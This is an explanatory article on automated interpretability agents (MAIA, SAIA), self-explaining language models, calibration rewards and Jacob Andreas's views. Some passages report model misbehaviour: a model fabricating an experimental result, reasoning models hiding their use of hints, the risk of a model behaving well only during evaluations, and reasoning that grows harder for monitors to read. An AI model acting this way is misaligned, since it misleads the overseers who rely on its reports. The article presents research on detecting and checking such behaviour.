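Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues wrote that agents outperformed non-interactive methods, but for concepts the agent only matched them, and only when it had the ten examples, two of which were always relevant to the function. Without them, the agent tended to begin with everyday words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids. Experiments helped more with relations, probably because those functions had exceptions to find.

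### MAIA

MAIA, the multimodal automated interpretability agent, is the system that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024. It combines exemplars with experiments and applies both to image networks. Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann shared first authorship of both this paper and FIND, and Andreas was one of several co-authors. At MAIA's core is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its main tools are:

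- a search for the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which draws new test images from written prompts
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, which changes one thing in a picture
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes images without knowing the current hypotheses
- a log of earlier results.

MAIA receives a description of its tools and a task, such as describing one neuron. It writes a short Python program that runs an experiment, and gets back activations and images with the most active regions highlighted. It then lists hypotheses, writes another program to test them and revises the list. When it is confident, it gives a description and a short label.

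MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one such investigation. The neuron's exemplars showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA first guessed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and it generated and edited images to test each guess. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the activation, which suggested that the neuron responded to neckwear. MILAN could not have distinguished necks from ties, because they appeared together in the exemplars.

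### How good are MAIA's descriptions?

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image networks. Eight researchers labelled a quarter of these neurons using the same tools. To score a label, GPT-4 chose seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron if the label was right and seven for images that should not, from a pool based on all the competing labels. Another image generator made the images, and Rott Shaham's team measured the neuron's activation. They also tested CLIP-Dissect, a 2022 method that uses an image-and-text model to match neurons to words without running experiments. The table shows how much higher the average activation was on matching images than on unrelated ones, so a larger number means a better label.

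| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, but CLIP-Dissect did slightly better than MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP. The paper's overall DINO averages for MAIA and the experts seem to be wrong, because its results for individual layers imply about 2.1 for MAIA and 3.3 for the experts. If the layer results are right, MAIA did much better than MILAN on DINO but much worse than the experts.

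Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA's labels were often on par with the experts'. In their test with ordinary people, though, participants did best with the experts' labels on every network, which suggests a remaining gap. Participants read a label and chose which of four sets of images activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Depending on the network, they were right 48% to 66% of the time with MILAN's labels, 65% to 79% with MAIA's and 70% to 85% with the experts'.

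The evidence that MAIA labels neurons as well as experts do is stronger for 85 synthetic neurons, which the researchers built from an object detector so that they knew the correct labels. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to an expert's 53% of the time. But the detector can recognise only fairly simple concepts, so these neurons are probably easier to describe than many real ones.

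### Removing a shortcut and finding a bias

In the more convincing of MAIA's two applications, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. Its accuracy was 73.1% on test images where the pairings changed. They then had MAIA test whether each of the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer responded to a breed or to its background. A simple classifier trained on the same unbalanced data, using only the 22 neurons MAIA kept, reached 83.7%.

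The comparisons suggest that MAIA's experiments helped. Random sets of 22 neurons averaged 70.5%, a standard statistical selection of 22 reached 75.7%, and selection by MILAN's labels reached 78.6%. When GPT-4V labelled the exemplars without running experiments, the result was only 69.0%, so a stronger model doesn't explain MAIA's success. With a small balanced dataset, the statistical method did better than MAIA, at 86.5%.

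The second application was a search for bias in an ImageNet classifier. MAIA generated pictures of a given class and looked for kinds that the classifier gave low scores. It found that the classifier was likely to get black labradors wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues called this work exploratory and said it found only broad categories of failure.

### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA can't run a reliable experiment if its tools produce the wrong images. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and the generator did poorly on requests like a flagpole without a flag. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator, raised activations on matching images for ResNet-152 and CLIP, but not for DINO.

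MAIA itself is prone to confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the neuron's exemplars, then gave the neuron a label specific to that scene without testing anything else. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that people still need to supervise MAIA, and that its failure to find a problem doesn't show that there is none.

Another limitation was that MAIA depended on a commercial model. In 2024 the researchers tried replacing GPT-4V with LLaVA-Next, an open model, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses, and sometimes invented results. After testing a picture of a dog, Gemini reported an activation for a cat picture it had never generated. Much of LLaVA-Next's code did not run. By 2026 researchers were using MAIA with local models anyway. *AnyBottle* (2026)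 labels visual concepts with a shortened MAIA prompt written for local models, with instructions to try one to three test images or edits at a time and conclude after 25 rounds.

### An agent that checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Christy Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce premature conclusions. Andreas was again a co-author, and Rott Shaham was the last author. The paper's agent, SAIA, looks for features that a vision model relies on to recognise something, such as flowers when it recognises a vase. SAIA works like MAIA until it reaches a conclusion. Then a separate language model writes prompts for two sets of images, with and without the suspected feature, and SAIA compares the vision model's average scores on them. If the averages are too close, SAIA starts another round of experiments. It can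 run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its explanation.

To measure whether this helps, the researchers built 130 test models with 18 known kinds of reliance. Each combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen feature is missing. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better with each round, and better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model, or even the best of ten such agents. But the measure is close to the check that SAIA uses to revise its answers, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A separate, more informative comparison showed a real but modest gain. When the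 reliance was strong, a language model given the correct answer chose SAIA's explanation over each rival's about 60% of the time.

The difference was larger for combinations of features. When a model relied on two features together, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, while the MAIA-style agent never did. When either feature was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

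SAIA also found reliances in widely used models. CLIP recognises scientists partly by a traditional laboratory setting, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On the test models, however, SAIA was worse at finding unusual reliances, such as that of an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggested that the underlying language model's priors limit which hypotheses the agent considers. That would be a serious weakness in an auditor, because people most need help finding the reliances they wouldn't expect.

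## Models that explain themselves, and Andreas's public views, 2023 to 2026

MILAN and MAIA describe a network from the outside. A language model produces words, so it could in principle describe itself, but its words don't always match what researchers read from its representations. Liu, Casper and colleagues, with Andreas as last author, investigated why in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023).

### Why answers and representations disagree

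Liu and colleagues compared two ways of getting a factual answer from a language model. A query asks the model the question and compares the probabilities of the possible answers. A probe uses the model's representation of the question and a proposed answer to predict whether that answer is correct. Asked whether Sting is a police officer, one model gave a high probability to "yes", while the probe favoured "no". Several earlier studies had compared this kind of mismatch to lying.

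Queries and probes both produce probabilities, so Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each one was:

- Confabulation: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: queries do better on some questions and probes on others.

They took the word "deception" from earlier work and did not mean by it that the model intends anything. In their view, a model that believed one thing and chose to say another would show this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that a model did this.

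They tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true or false statements (CREAK). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the results of combining the two methods.

| Questions and model | Query | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
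| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes did better every time, but Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its queries were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other with confidence.

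The combined method takes a weighted average of the two probabilities. If the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and the query gives it 0.90, the average with equal weights is 0.675, so the combined method correctly answers a question that the probe alone would have got wrong. In Liu and colleagues' figures for SciQ, the gains are less than half the probe's advantage over the query (1.9 points against 4.5 for GPT-J), although they described the gains as nearly as large. Even a small gain means that the query has some information the probe misses.

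Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases. But the queries there did little better than chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results substantially. The probe also had an unfair advantage because it was trained on labelled answers, which the query didn't use. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying it beat probing the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

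Liu and colleagues concluded that most mismatches came from different prediction pathways rather than a hidden intent to give wrong answers. The evidence supports this for the two models they studied, but both are far weaker than the models of 2026. They expected that later models might relate their representations to their text in more complex ways.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

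If ordinary training can narrow the gap between a model's answers and its representations, it might also teach the model to report on those representations. Andreas told Zewe in 2026 that perhaps researchers could "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate" instead of relying on external tools.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this. They kept one model, the target, unchanged, and fine-tuned an explainer to answer questions about it. When the explainer starts as a copy of the target, they call the result self-explanation, though strictly the copy describes the model it used to be. The explainers learned three tasks:

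- Describe a feature. The explainer receives a direction in the target's representations, inserted where a word's representation would normally go, and writes what activates it, such as "city names".
- Predict the result of an intervention. The target completes "Paris is the capital of", but with part of its representation replaced by the matching part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
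- Predict the effect of a hint. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

In the first task, the explainers described features that sparse autoencoders had found in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on features left out of their training and scored the descriptions in two ways. For the first score, a language model compared each description with an existing label. For the second, a language model, called the simulator, read the description and predicted how strongly the feature would activate on each word of a text. The simulator score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the simulator score for whole representations, which the explainers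 never saw in training.

| Explainer | Match with label | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, whole representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (earlier version) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat version) | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger) | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (different family) | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
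| Copy the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues concluded that a model has "privileged access" to its own internals, because it explains itself better than other models do. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B explains its own internals clearly better than Qwen does on every measure, and better than its larger relative does on whole representations, but the earlier Llama version does about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

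The similarity between the two models' representations seems to be what matters. Qwen and the larger Llama needed an extra component to translate the target's representations into their own format. The larger Llama's score on whole representations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained this component to align that model's representations with the target's. Much of the "privileged access" may therefore come from compatible formats.

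The advantage is still useful in practice because labelling features takes a lot of resources. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores when explaining itself, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

For the other two tasks, the main experiment used Qwen3-8B as the target. After training, Qwen correctly predicted the full result of an intervention on itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task and 5.0% for Qwen without the training. The differences were larger for hints, where the figures were 83.4% for trained Qwen, 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. Untrained Qwen rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers did change.

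The hint result may have a simpler explanation than introspection. An explainer nearly identical to the target could predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed by answering the question without the hint itself. It would not need to inspect how the target reached its answer.

### When a fluent self-report is false

Training a model on explanations could merely teach it to sound convincing. Li and colleagues cited earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so someone who read only that reasoning could not have known about it.

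Their intervention experiments partly address this objection. Anyone with access to the model can test a prediction such as "The answer will change to Italy", and the scores come from cases the explainer had not seen. But at a 64% success rate, more than a third of the predictions were wrong in some respect, and wrong predictions read as fluently as right ones. The feature descriptions have weaker support, because the explainers learned them from labels produced by existing interpretability methods. Huang and colleagues had found that such labels for neurons are often wrong and reveal little about causes.

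Li and colleagues wrote that self-reports "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". They also warned that accurate-sounding reports could lead people to trust a model too much, and that a system with a better understanding of itself might be better at deception, for example by behaving well only during evaluations.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, with Andreas again as last author, placed self-explanation within a broader programme. They argued that developers usually judge each answer separately, although many failures appear only when several answers are compared. They proposed a score φ for groups of answers. To test for sycophancy, for instance, ask the same question twice and mention the user's opinion only once. If the two answers agree, φ is 0, and if they differ, φ is −1. Training then maximises

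L + λ · E[φ]

where L is the usual training objective, E is an average over related inputs and λ sets how much consistency counts.

When a model describes its own behaviour, the description can be compared with what the model does, and training can change either one to match the other. For example, a model could write prompts that it predicts will make it break a rule, and developers could train it to resist the ones that work.

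Consistency doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can be consistently wrong. Pres and colleagues acknowledged that a model might also satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict, which is why they kept L in the objective. They cited a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. They also noted that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure obsolete, and replied that they would constrain a model's behaviour and leave its architecture alone.

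### Teaching a model to say how sure it is

A model's stated confidence is one of the easiest self-reports to check, because anyone who knows the right answers can count how often the model is correct when its stated confidence is 80%. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

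Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

One might worry that a model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to

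p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so for any given answer, the model earns the highest expected reward by reporting its true chance of being correct. That reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. Other scoring rules can favor a wrong answer. With the common logarithmic penalty, a model that accurately reports 50% confidence expects a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

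Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after theirs. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

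A model can have a small gap even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence has no gap. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. Their model scored 0.69, and the ordinarily trained model scored 0.50, which is chance. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points with ordinary training and 21 with the new method, which is still large enough to mislead a user.

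### Turning a network's activity into text

By 2026 AI companies were developing similar methods for their own models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, trains one copy of its Claude model to put an activation into words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original tests the description without needing a label. A person could still misunderstand the description, because the second copy might rely on details that a reader would overlook or misread. The method helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes reply to English questions in other languages.

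Such tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks fully towards safety work with nearer-term uses. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic's production monitors are beginning to use it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

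### What Andreas has said in public

Andreas's most detailed public remarks concern world models, a system's internal representations of the situation a text describes. In the 2024 summer-school lecture, Andreas said that long, coherent stories about imaginary situations make it hard to argue that language models only manipulate strings. In this account, a good predictor infers the state of the world behind the text, works out what could happen next and describes it. Andreas called this "maybe the only way to really, really, really reliably do language generation".

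This argument is the same as the 2022 one, except that it is about the state of the world instead of the author. It also has the same limitation. Andreas acknowledged that real models might represent the world only in a "half-baked way".

Andreas discussed his essay "Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building" in an October 2024 interview on The Gradient Podcast. He and the interviewer talked about what counts as a world model and whether one network might have several. One example was Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which the programme's outline links to a "bag of heuristics". They also discussed how to turn broad questions about meaning into precise ones about language models.

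In the abstract for a talk at a 2025 workshop on assessing world models, part of the machine-learning conference ICML, Andreas wrote that some of the disputes are about terminology but "the most important questions are empirical". His view differs somewhat from that of Bender and Koller, who meant their argument to settle the matter in principle.

On 1 October 2025, Andreas gave a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, "Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models", that was closer to the work on confidence. According to the center's page *Jacob Andreas*, he discussed what it means for a model to "know" something and how the model should communicate uncertainty to its users.

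According to the summary of *AI's Language Leap*, an MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast episode, Andreas discussed the critical role of human oversight when organisations deploy AI, and he sees keeping up with the "moving target" of AI progress as a challenge for both teachers and industry.

Andreas has also spoken to groups that work on AI safety. His March 2025 CV lists talks at a workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in June 2023, at Anthropic in July 2023 and at the UK AI Safety Institute in May 2024. It also lists an appearance before the US House intelligence committee in September 2023. The CV gives only places and dates, so it is not evidence of his views on catastrophic risk or regulation.

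In the November 2026 profile, Andreas recalled that researchers used to debug systems by checking whether their parameters made sense. He also told Zewe that he urges his students to learn in depth how the technology works, because that knowledge will set them apart "in a world where everyone has access to a coding agent".
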